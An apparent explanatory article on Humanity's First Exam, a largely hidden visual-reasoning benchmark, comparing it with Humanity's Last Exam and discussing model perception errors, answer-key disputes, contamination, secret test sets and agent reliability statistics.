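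Counting is hard in this format because one mug may cover several patches, and two mugs may share a patch. The model has to work out which patches belong together, and it can't point at each mug as it goes. Tracing a line requires linking many patches in the right order, and one wrong turn at a crossing leads to the wrong end. Exact position can get lost because a token summarizes a whole square. Many encoders also learned by matching pictures to captions, and an encoder can match a photo to "coffee mugs on a counter" without recording which mug is in front.

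### How good are current models at basic seeing?

In the 2024 paper *Vision Language Models Are Blind*, Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues showed that leading models often failed to tell whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. In January 2026, *BabyVision* found that most leading models still scored well below the average three-year-old on visual tasks that required little language. They were particularly weak at following an object or line across a picture.

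Newer models are much better at some of this. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, gave eight models 2,876 visual questions in November. Three people had to answer each question correctly before it could go in, and the researchers then removed questions that models already found easy. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of HFE's winner, did best. Its results and those of an older OpenAI model show how uneven the progress has been:

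| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognizing mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Judging colors | 37.2% | 65.4% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |

Line tracing resembles one of the 2024 tests, in which models had to follow colored paths across a simple subway map. Models have clearly improved at that kind of task but still count poorly. Some of the counting questions, though, take far more work than counting the mugs in HFE. One asks how many rings in a picture are exactly the same color as a marked ring. The answer is 106, and Astra gave 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries. Many people would also lose count unless they marked the rings as they went.

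A model got credit on this benchmark if any of its three tries was right, so Astra got over a third of the questions wrong on all three tries. Its successor solved every family on HFE within four tries. HFE's pictures must be considerably easier.

Models can also be consistently wrong. One of Su and colleagues' pictures has a speech bubble with the made-up word "cirto". Four models, including Astra, read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries, apparently substituting a more likely word for the one in the picture. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which presents a benchmark of intuitive judgments about pictures, has more examples. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that a library shelf had no room for two more white books, although it had gaps for them.

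### What more reasoning does

Kelly and colleagues also tested whether models do better when they reason for longer. The extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. Their abstract doesn't give the size of the gains, and Rojas and Faisal don't report which models and settings the experiment used.

Ding and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a much smaller scale, and their results show how large the difference can be. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, two kinds of extra help. One was more visual tokens. The other was written reasoning, in which the model worked through each question five times and the most common answer counted. The table shows its accuracy on 191 questions about small objects in large pictures and on 436 geometry problems with figures:

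| Setting | Small objects | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Few visual tokens, direct answer | 59.2% | 54.1% |
| More visual tokens, direct answer | 82.7% | 56.2% |
| Few visual tokens, written reasoning | 58.1% | 72.5% |
| More visual tokens, written reasoning | 82.7% | 75.0% |

More visual tokens raised accuracy on small objects by over 23 points, while reasoning did not help. On geometry, reasoning added 18 points and visual tokens only two. Both sets of questions have pictures, so which method helps depends on whether the hard part is seeing the picture or working something out from it. When a second small model, InternVL3.5-8B, had more visual tokens, reasoning lowered its accuracy on small objects from 69.6% with direct answers to 51.8%.

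These models are far weaker than HFE's leaders, but some larger models show the same pattern. In *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-4o's average accuracy on visual puzzles by only 1.1%. It helped little or not at all with counting patterns, spotting differences between pictures and judging three-dimensional space, and sometimes made results worse. GPT-5-mini improved noticeably when its reasoning budget went from low to moderate, but further increases brought smaller and smaller gains.

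A little reasoning may help because many visual questions combine several judgments. To answer the question about the mugs, a model has to decide which mugs are in front and which have steam, then combine the two. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) found in *From Perception to Integration* that four models could make single judgments like these without written reasoning but often struggled to combine them. When the models did reason, the combined answer often became available before they stopped. The researchers used a small detector to stop the reasoning at that point, which shortened it by 79.1% on one benchmark and 74.5% on another. Average accuracy rose by about three points on both.

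Text questions are different because a model can keep checking its work against the exact wording. If it has to avoid the letter "e", it can write a draft, spell out each word, find the "e" in "waves" and replace the word. Each check uses information the model has just written down.

This difference may also explain part of the 73%. In an invented example, a model makes 100 visual mistakes and 100 other mistakes when it reasons briefly. If longer reasoning removes 20 of the visual mistakes and 70 of the others, 80 of the remaining 110 mistakes are visual, which is 73%. The visual share rises even though the model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. The share on HFE might therefore have been lower at lower reasoning settings.

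### Was the detail ever there?

Longer reasoning improves accuracy on visual questions only slightly, probably because it can't recover details that the vision encoder failed to record. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) attributes visual errors mainly to inadequate perception and missing knowledge, and recommends improving the vision encoder instead of relying on more elaborate reasoning. Ding and colleagues' result on small objects fits this explanation, because more visual tokens fixed many errors that reasoning could not.

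It can't fully explain the leaders' mistakes on HFE, however. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the same picture produces the same visual tokens every time. If a model counts the mugs correctly on five tries out of six, those tokens must contain enough information to make 4 the most likely answer. The leaders' perfect ceilings suggest that this is usually true for them. The detail is probably there but ambiguous, so the model sometimes counts a mug near the edge of the front row as in front and sometimes doesn't.

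With extra reasoning, the model could count several times in that case and take the most common answer. This helps less than it would if the counts were independent, because an early mistake influences every later count in the same answer. Three independent counts, each with a five-in-six chance of being right, would give a correct majority about 93% of the time.

A model can also encode a detail clearly but not use it in its answer. Ding and colleagues showed this with other researchers' edited pictures of familiar things, such as animals with an extra leg. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B to draw a box around each item and, separately, to count the items. At the lower visual-token setting, it drew the right number of boxes for 28.6% of the questions but gave the right count for only 4.2%. For one edited pig, the boxes matched the changed legs, but the answer was the same as for an ordinary pig. When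 the boxes were right, putting them before the question fixed this kind of mistake without a better encoder.

### Cropping, zooming and measuring

Image tools are another way around the problem. A model that can run code can crop a picture, enlarge part of it, or measure distances in pixels, and then look at the result. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models such tools for 161 questions about scientific images and asked each question three times.

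One question asks for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, read from a scale at the side of a picture that is only 412 by 409 pixels. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture four times, looked again and answered correctly. Enlarging a picture spreads the same detail over more patches, so the encoder may lose less of it when summarizing each one. Anyone could try this with HFE's public pictures by cropping or enlarging them before sending them to a model.

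Tools don't guarantee a right answer, though. On the same question, Grok 4.7 looked at 20 images, drew grids and reference lines, and still answered wrongly. It seems to have measured the position of the printed label instead of the spot itself. More inspection didn't generally help either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

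Tools don't remove inconsistency either. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 64% of the questions correctly on all three runs, and GPT-6 Astra answered 63%. Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, each solved about three quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% all three times. These questions require scientific knowledge as well as good vision, so the scores aren't comparable with HFE's.

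The models had no tools on HFE, so they had to rely on the encoder's first output for each picture. VIALS-AA doesn't show how much tools would have helped them, because all its scores are from models with tools.

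## How does it differ from Humanity's Last Exam?

Google's exam differs from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which its name plays on, in several ways, including the use of tools. HLE consists of 2,500 questions for specialists, and developers sometimes let their models use tools to answer them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, released HLE in January 2025. *Nature* published their paper on it, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a year later.

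HLE's makers introduced it in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #46* as the final comprehensive benchmark of closed-ended academic questions, meaning questions with one definite answer. The University of Sydney (2026) lists some of them, including one that asks for a translation of ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and another that asks how many paired tendons a certain hummingbird bone supports. Few people could answer either question.

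### How people wrote questions that models couldn't answer

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. According to Scale Labs, they competed for $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) screened out questions that leading models could answer. It tested text questions on six models and questions with pictures on four. All the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Expert reviewers then chose among these.

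HFE also selected its seed questions for model failures, but one wrong answer in 20 attempts was enough. If attempts fail independently, an exact-answer text question has these chances of getting through the two filters:

| Chance that one attempt fails | Passes HFE's panel | Passes HLE's filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | Practically never |
| 20% | 99% | 0.006% |
| 50% | Almost always | 1.6% |
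| 90% | Almost always | 53% |
| 99% | Almost always | 94% |

HFE could therefore include questions that models usually answer correctly, while HLE accepted almost only questions that models nearly always missed. HLE's filter lowered the first scores much more than HFE's did. OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full HLE in early 2025, at 8.0%. It was also one of the models used to filter the questions, so it had already failed every exact-answer question once before its official test.

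Some of that 8% may have been luck. About 600 of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, and random guessing on these would earn up to 4.8% of the total. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

### Measuring overconfidence

HLE also tests how well models' confidence matches their accuracy. Each model gives a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. If a model is well calibrated, about half of its answers with 50% confidence are right.

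To calculate the calibration error, testers group answers with similar confidence and find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They square the differences, average them with more weight on larger groups, and take the square root. A model that claimed 91% confidence every time but got 8% right would have an error of 83 points. o1's error was also 83 points, so it was usually very sure of its wrong answers.

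The error can fall without a model getting better at identifying its mistakes. If the same model later got 74% right and still reported 91% confidence every time, its error would fall to 17 points, but its confidence still wouldn't indicate which answers were wrong. HFE's main score doesn't count confidence. A wrong guess about whether a mug is in front lowers the score by the same amount whether the model's response expresses doubt or certainty.

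### From 8% to 74%

The 8% record lasted weeks. In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Fortune (2025) reported that it scored 26.6%. OpenAI noted particularly large gains in chemistry, mathematics, and the humanities and social sciences. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE with tools, 66 points above o1's score from less than two years earlier. Some of the gain came from the tools, which o1 didn't have. They let a model look up obscure facts. HLE's makers tried to exclude questions that a quick web search could answer, but a capable agent can search for longer and combine several sources.

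### The dispute over wrong answers

Some of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam are probably wrong, which limits the score that even an excellent model can get. FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI agents for science, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them (±3.7 points). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of this element, which decay in about a thousandth of a second, and calculations suggest it would be solid at room temperature.

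FutureHouse blamed the incentives, since contributors earned money and credit for questions that models got wrong. A wrong official answer reliably makes every model fail, and reviewers were unlikely to catch all of these errors. They spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. HFE's filter carries the same risk, but it is more serious in HLE because most questions were accepted only if every model failed them. Errors are also harder to find in HLE, because checking a question about a hummingbird's tendons takes expertise that recounting coffee mugs doesn't.

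HLE's makers, Phan and colleagues, did their own checks and found a smaller problem. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers overall, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, so much of the gap between the two sides' estimates comes from how many experts have to object. An objection doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, because the expert may be mistaken, but even 18% is a lot for an answer key.

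If 15.4% of the answers are wrong and a model never matches one of them, the highest possible score is 84.6%. Fable's 74.2% would then mean that it got about 88% of the remaining questions right. A score well above 85% might be suspicious, because a model that has memorized the answers can easily match the wrong ones.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted. HLE's makers announced a version that they would keep correcting, and later HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its Intelligence Index and scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it.

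That doesn't mean Opus 5.5 was six points behind Fable, because the questions differ and Artificial Analysis allows no tools. In HLE-Diamond, 272 questions (27%) have images, compared with 14% in the full exam. If all its questions come from the original exam, HLE-Diamond includes about 80% of the original's image questions but only a third of the others. Models that can't process images receive only the text of these questions and will probably get most of them wrong.

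### The two exams side by side

| | Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's First Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Who can answer | Specialists, each in their own field | Most people, without special knowledge |
| Success | One right answer to a question | 16 right answers across four related questions |
| Tools | Depends on the tester | None |
| Questions with images | 14% | 58% |
| Size | 2,500 separate questions | 544 questions in 136 families |
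| Secrecy | All 2,500 public, plus a private set | 112 public, 432 hidden |

The difference in size affects how precisely each exam measures a model. The textbook formula for a simple percentage gives Fable's score a margin of error of 1.7 points on HLE and 7.4 points on HFE. A two-point lead could therefore be meaningful on HLE, but usually not on HFE.

Google keeps most of Humanity's First Exam private, whereas Phan and colleagues published the main set of questions in Humanity's Last Exam and kept extra ones private. They use the private questions to check whether models have overfitted, or learned the public questions too specifically. A model that does much better on the public questions than on similar private ones has probably seen the public ones before.

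### Why 74.2% and 73.7% are not the same result

Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE and 73.7% on HFE's family score. The scoring rules differ, so the similar scores don't mean that Fable is about as good at expert questions as at easy ones.

On HLE, Fable got about 645 of 2,500 questions wrong. On HFE it lost the equivalent of 36 of 136 families, but a single wrong answer is enough to lose two thirds of a family's credit. If HFE scored each answer separately, as HLE does, Fable's score would be much higher, probably between 86% and 97%. Its ceiling on HFE was at least 98.5%, which probably means it could solve nearly every question within four tries. In that case, it got about half or more of its attempts right even in the families it lost, so at most about 14% of all its answers were wrong.

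Fable's HLE score would probably fall under HFE's rule, which requires a model to answer each question correctly four times out of four. The score would stay at 74.2% only if Fable always got the same questions right, and it would fall to about 30% if Fable had a 74.2% chance of answering each question correctly on every try. The true figure is probably in between.

So Fable is much better at the easy questions when both exams count single answers, even though it had tools only on HLE.

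### Would the exams rank models differently?

Fable's scores on the two exams aren't enough to show whether the exams favor different models, because that requires at least two models with scores on both. The Intelligence Index isn't a good substitute for HLE scores, because HLE-Diamond makes up only 10% of it. Fable ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra on the index and below it on HFE, but a ten-point lead on HLE-Diamond would add only one point to a model's index total, so Fable's advantage could easily come from other tests.

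To compare the exams fairly, researchers would give HFE's 18 models the HLE-Diamond questions under the same conditions, without tools. The weakest models would probably do badly on both exams, so the overall rankings could look similar even if the leaders came in a completely different order. Researchers would do better to compare the leaders separately. They should also compare scores on text questions alone, because a larger share of HFE's questions include pictures.

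### Do expert questions measure the wrong thing?

HLE is a good example of the specialized benchmarks that Kelly and colleagues criticize. A high HLE score is almost no help in predicting whether a model can count the items on a shop's shelves. Even for someone who needs expert help, the score may mean less than it seems to. HLE's questions are clear and have known answers, whereas a researcher has to decide which question to ask and often can't be sure that it has an answer. Phan and colleagues accept this limit, writing that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but wouldn't by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

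However, HFE can't replace HLE. So many ceilings on HFE are near-perfect that it can barely distinguish between the leading models at their best. One might be able to translate Palmyrene and another might not, and HFE wouldn't show the difference. That difference matters to a historian who can check a proposed translation but might not have found it alone.

A model's best performance also matters for safety, because someone who wants help making a dangerous chemical can ask many times and needs only one good answer. To regulators worried about this, a model that succeeds once in four tries may be almost as concerning as one that always succeeds. HLE is only a rough guide to this risk, since most of its questions have nothing to do with weapons, but a test of easy questions wouldn't measure it at all.

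The skills behind a good HLE score may also help with simple tasks, at least when a model only has to answer correctly once. Frank Downing of the investment firm ARK Invest told Fortune that when deep research set its record on HLE, it also set one on GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions that are simple for people but hard for most AI assistants. This is only one agent, though, and web search probably helped it on both tests.

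## How do the hackathon and the hidden questions keep the exam current?

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 92.4% on HFE, so even a perfect model could beat it by only 7.6 points. As more models approach 100%, scores will no longer distinguish the best ones. Suppose one future model fails 3% of families and another fails 1%. The first would fail about four of the 136 families and the second about one, and chance could easily hide the difference. By the textbook formula, it would take about 375 families to tell the two models apart.

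Google chose the seed questions because models available in May and June 2026 got them wrong, and developers will fix many of those weaknesses. Google is therefore asking the public for questions that today's models get wrong. It also keeps most of the existing questions secret, so that scores don't rise just because models have seen the answers.

### What the hackathon asks for

The hackathon opened on Kaggle on 24 November, together with the exam, and runs until 15 December 2026. Anyone can submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas describes the prizes, worth $50,000, as Kaggle "swag" rather than cash. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) offered $500,000 in cash. People have less reason to submit bad questions in bulk for merchandise than for cash, but they also have less reason to spend a week looking for good ones.

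Rojas says winning entries should help shape future versions of the exam, which doesn't necessarily mean the exam will include them. Neither Rojas nor Faisal reports what an entry must contain, how the judges will choose winners, or which models must fail a question for it to qualify.

If a wrong answer from any model is enough to win the hackathon, entrants will find it easiest to look for mistakes in a weak model, and those questions may not help separate the leading models. Astra answered every prompt correctly all six times in at least 122 of the 136 families. Questions that it gets wrong are hard to find, but the exam needs them most.

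Some entries will be flukes. Someone who asks a model 200 different questions, each with a 0.5% chance of a wrong answer, has a 63% chance of seeing at least one mistake. The model would answer that question correctly 199 times in 200, however absurd the mistake may look in a screenshot. Judges could remove most flukes by asking each question ten more times and requiring at least two wrong answers. A question that the model misses 0.5% of the time would then pass about 0.1% of the time, while one that it misses 20% of the time would pass 62% of the time.

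A good entry would be only a seed, and Google would still have to write three variants and check that people find the question easy. In the first round, 136 of 321 seeds became families. At that rate, 100 good entries would produce about 42 new families.

Entries also can't be as secret as questions that Google writes itself. The entrant knows the answer, has probably typed the question into several companies' chatbots, and may have posted a chatbot's wrong answer online. Google could avoid this by treating an entry as an idea for a family and writing all four prompts afresh. For example, if someone submitted a picture of a clock that models misread, the hidden family could use pictures of four new clocks.

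### What earlier contests learned

Dynabench, a website that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, made this kind of search routine. Douwe Kiela and colleagues described it in a 2021 paper. A person wrote a question or sentence meant to fool a model and saw the model's answer at once. If the model got it wrong, other people checked that the writer was right. Researchers could then train a better model on the collected examples and start another round against it, so the test got harder as models improved.

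Later research found both benefits and drawbacks in training on such examples. Eric Wallace and colleagues (2022) ran 20 rounds of a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on the examples written to fool them made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on ordinary examples. But Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues (2021) found that question-answering models trained this way usually did better on other questions written to fool a model and worse on a varied set of other tests.

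HFE uses such questions for testing rather than training, but it could have a similar problem. People trying to fool a model write questions they expect it to get wrong, and once a trick succeeds, others copy it. The hackathon might bring in hundreds of questions about counting objects and hardly any about reading bus timetables, even if more people need help with timetables. Limiting the number of winners for each skill would help.

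HLE also asked the public for questions, but its organizers wanted experts. The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* strongly encouraged contributors to have at least five years' experience in a technical job or be at least doctoral students, because undergraduates' questions had tended to be too easy. Queen Mary University of London's *EECS researchers win prestigious AI benchmark competition* names two of its computer scientists, Marc Roth and Søren Riis, among the winners. HFE's hackathon doesn't require such expertise, so many more people can write an entry, and anyone can check one.

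Kaggle's other contests in 2026 required more work from entrants. The $200,000 contest in March was for whole tests of mental abilities. *Google DeepMind's AGI Framework Tackles Tech Industry's Measurement Problem* (2026) explains that Google had listed ten such abilities and wanted help with those hardest to measure. A smaller contest ran from 23 September to 11 October, with $2,500 for five winners. Entrants had to build a benchmark on any subject, run it on real models, and publish a post about the results with a link to the benchmark, according to DEV Community's *Join the Kaggle Benchmarking Challenge*.

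Publishing everything suits a contest whose purpose is to share findings. If HFE's hackathon published every entry from the start, none could go into the hidden part of the exam unchanged.

### Which questions are public?

Google has published 112 of the 544 prompts, the equivalent of 28 families, and keeps the other 432 private. Kelly and colleagues call the public part "stratified", meaning they sampled from each group of questions separately so that it would resemble the whole exam.

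The public prompts have a CC-BY-4.0 license, so anyone may copy, change and republish them, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. The license doesn't stop a company from training a model on them.

### How published answers reach a model

A company could train on the public questions to raise its score, but leaks can also happen by accident. Developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web, which may include a test's questions and answers. Rojas and Faisal both print the answer to the neon sign question. A model trained on either article could learn to answer with those five colors without being able to read the sign.

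Developers can try to remove test questions from their training data, usually by searching for matching strings of words. This catches exact copies but can miss a translation, a paraphrase or a forum post that discusses the answer. It also misses copies of a question's picture that have different text around them.

Chatbot conversations could also put the public questions, along with corrections to wrong answers, into the next model's training data. People who read about the exam will try its public questions on their favorite model and correct it when it gets one wrong, and some companies train on users' conversations unless the user opts out.

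Variants don't fully prevent memorization, because Google has published variants as well as seeds, and a model could memorize all four answers in a public family.

Memorizing the public answers would raise a model's official score, which covers all 544 prompts, including the public ones. If Claude Fable 5.2 currently does equally well on the public and private prompts, memorizing would raise its score from 73.7% to about 79.1%, almost level with Gemini 4 Carbon. Astra would gain only about 1.6 points. Google could prevent this by ranking models on the private prompts alone.

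Comparing results on the public and private questions can also expose memorization, which is why Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has a private set. The Center for AI Safety made the private questions eligible for prizes and co-authorship too, so contributors lost neither if their questions stayed secret.

The comparison works better for weaker models. Suppose Fable fails 36 of HFE's families outright and Google picked the 28 public ones at random. The chance of Fable passing all 28 without having memorized anything is less than one in 10,000, so a perfect public score would be very suspicious. If Astra fails ten families, the chance is about 9%.

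### What secrecy can't do

Hiding a question keeps it off the web, but to test a competitor's model, Google normally still has to send the question to the competitor's servers.

Testing one model on the private prompts takes 2,592 requests, with six attempts per prompt. Rojas reports that the evaluation containers, the closed-off software environments where the tests run, have no internet access. That should stop a program from looking up answers or posting questions online, but the company whose model is being tested can still see the questions.

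Google doesn't need to send the answers, but withholding them protects HFE much less than it would protect a test for experts. A company that collected hidden HLE questions would need specialists to solve them, whereas any employee could answer all 432 HFE questions in about seven hours, at a minute each. There is no sign that any company has done this. According to Isaac and colleagues, outside tests have long been protected by contracts and "zero-logging" arrangements, under which a company keeps no record of the prompts. But these depend on trust, because the evaluator can't see what happens on the company's servers.

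Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions. HLE had a bug bounty, a program that invites people to report errors. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*, participants had to send reports through a private form, and anyone who posted questions or errors publicly was disqualified. The program ended on 21 March 2025. Google could run something similar for the 112 public prompts, but outsiders couldn't report problems in the hidden ones, such as an ambiguous coffee mug in a picture.

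Google could publish some of the hidden families each year and replace them with new ones, some from hackathons. Outsiders could then check the old questions and see whether any mistakes had affected past rankings. If Google released 28 families a year, outsiders could check all the currently hidden ones after about four years.

Google could also use two hidden sets. In its 2025 contest, ARC Prize ranked entrants on a "semi-private" set of puzzles while the contest was running, then chose the winners using a separate private set. Google could keep some HFE families out of the regular leaderboard and use them only for an occasional check. A model that did much worse on these reserved families than on the regular hidden ones might have been trained on the regular ones. The reserved families would lose some of their value after the first check, because the companies' servers would have received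 them too.

### Could Google test a model without showing it the questions?

The double-blind pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 addresses this problem. Its sealed environment was an enclave, a part of a computer that protects data even from whoever runs the machine. An enclave can prove cryptographically which software it is running, so both sides can check the software before they hand over anything secret.

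OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an outside evaluation group, ran the first on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second on its own prompts. Both used software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that helps organizations work with data its owners keep private. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Hiding the responses matters because an answer like "green; yellow; white; blue; blue" reveals a good deal about the question.

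Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute had tried the software in 2024, but with public questions and GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download. The August pilot was the first in which both the model and the questions were confidential.

Neither Rojas nor Faisal mentions enclaves in connection with HFE, and Google probably didn't use them, since OpenAI, Anthropic and any other outside developer would have had to load their models into one. The pilot involved a single small Gemini model on Google's own cloud, which Google could agree to much more easily than OpenAI could agree to put Astra there. A cloud company that doesn't compete with either company might be a more acceptable host.

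### Keeping the scores comparable

The Kaggle leaderboard is live, so its order can change even if the questions stay the same. Rojas expects companies to keep adjusting their models' reasoning settings, and companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Each score should therefore come with the test date, the exact model version and the reasoning setting.

New questions would make old and new scores harder to compare. Suppose Google added 42 families from the hackathon and Astra passed 60% of them. Its overall score would fall from 92.4% to about 84.8%, although the model had not changed. A new model that scored 88% on the updated exam would be better than Astra but would look worse if compared with Astra's old score.

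Google could avoid this by giving the new families to all 18 models, which would take about 18,000 attempts. Testing old models will get harder over time, because companies eventually withdraw them. Keeping some of the original families in every version would at least let people compare new models with old ones on the same questions.

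## What do the scores tell someone who wants to rely on a model?

GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is a score for whole families. Faisal writes that the model "fails nearly 8% of the time", but only 2.2% of its single answers were wrong, even on questions selected for being difficult for models. The exam can't provide an error rate for checking a tax calculation or summarizing a contract clause, although Rojas applies the family figure to both. The exam barely tests arithmetic, and a question about a picture of coffee mugs has little in common with summarizing a contract.

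Even Astra's 2.2% error rate is an average that describes few real tasks. All its mistakes fell in 11 to 14 families of questions, where it got between 21% and 27% of its answers wrong. A user whose task resembles those families should expect a mistake every four or five tries, while other users may hardly ever see one, and the overall score doesn't show which group a task belongs to.

### Do small errors add up over a long task?

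If a task has *N* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent, all the steps succeed with probability *p*^*N*. This falls quickly:

| Chance that each step is right | Steps at which the chance of a perfect run drops below half |
|---|---|
| 97% | 23 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the 99% example but call it only a baseline.

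One problem is that some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose nine tasks in ten consist of steps that never fail, and the tenth consists of steps that fail 30% of the time. The average error rate is still 3%, but 90% of 23-step tasks succeed, compared with 50% if every step failed 3% of the time. Uneven error rates within a single task don't raise its chance of success, though. If 22 steps always succeed and the last succeeds 31% of the time, the average error rate is again 3%, but the task succeeds only 31% of the time.

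Researchers disagree about how linked errors affect reliability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) tested two models on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimated the models' reliability, except in very short runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) instead found that as tasks got longer, reliability fell faster than this multiplication predicts, and concluded that linked errors make long tasks much more likely to fail.

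That explanation seems wrong, because at a given error rate, more runs are free of mistakes when errors are linked than when they are independent. If two steps each fail 3% of the time, both succeed 94.1% of the time when the failures are independent, and 97% of the time when they always happen together. The longer tasks may have had harder steps, or the models may have got worse as the record of their earlier work grew.

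The formula also does not account for recovery from mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents. Coding agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Across all the kinds of work in the study, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

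Feedback made a large difference. Coding agents missed 76% of their mistakes through reasoning alone, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Agents doing general work in a computer terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. They had less feedback on whether a fix had worked.

Wang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how much recovery helps. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, while a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently and some chance of recovering. After 100 steps, about 5% of runs are free of errors if recovery is impossible, compared with about 60% if the chance of recovery is 25% per step. For a 23-step task, the figures are 50% without recovery and 83% with it.

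### How reliable are agents when researchers test them directly?

Kelly and colleagues call reliability "equally critical in agentic workflows", but HFE doesn't test agents, so people who want to use one need other evidence that it is reliable.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the research behind Princeton's HAL ranking, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 of the airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent tried every task five times under identical conditions. They also tested each agent with five paraphrases of each instruction, changes to the format of its tools' data, and a 20% chance of tool faults.

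Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs also gets 1, for perfect consistency, although it would score zero on HFE.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of new models, with a moderate rise on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. This measure also includes robustness to changes and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Most agents performed well despite tool faults, but many did worse when only the wording of an instruction changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which is compatible with HFE because a small model can be consistent by failing the same tasks every time.

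Recent models' average confidence matched their accuracy better than older models' did. On GAIA, however, recent models were not noticeably better than older ones at assigning higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. A user who checked only the answers an agent was unsure about would therefore miss many of its mistakes.

The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were also on HFE's calibration panel. HFE's leading models came out later and may be more reliable as agents. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one set of agent software for each benchmark, and other software might have given different results.

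### Which remedies suit which mistakes?

Asking a model the same question three times and taking the most common answer works well if the model is usually right. If each try is right with probability *p*, the tries are independent, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the most common answer is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

| One try right | Majority of three right | Majority of five right |
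|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

If a model answers a question correctly less than 50% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy, because the wrong answer usually gets the most votes. But if the wrong answers differ from one another, the right one can still get the most votes, given enough tries. Each try should be in a new conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it.

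Disagreement between tries is also a useful warning. If a model is right 90% of the time, three tries all give the right answer 72.9% of the time and all give the wrong one 0.1% of the time. A user could accept unanimous answers, check the other 27%, and almost never accept a mistake. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, 77% of its unanimous answers are wrong, so agreement is reassuring only if the user already has reason to think the model is good at the task.

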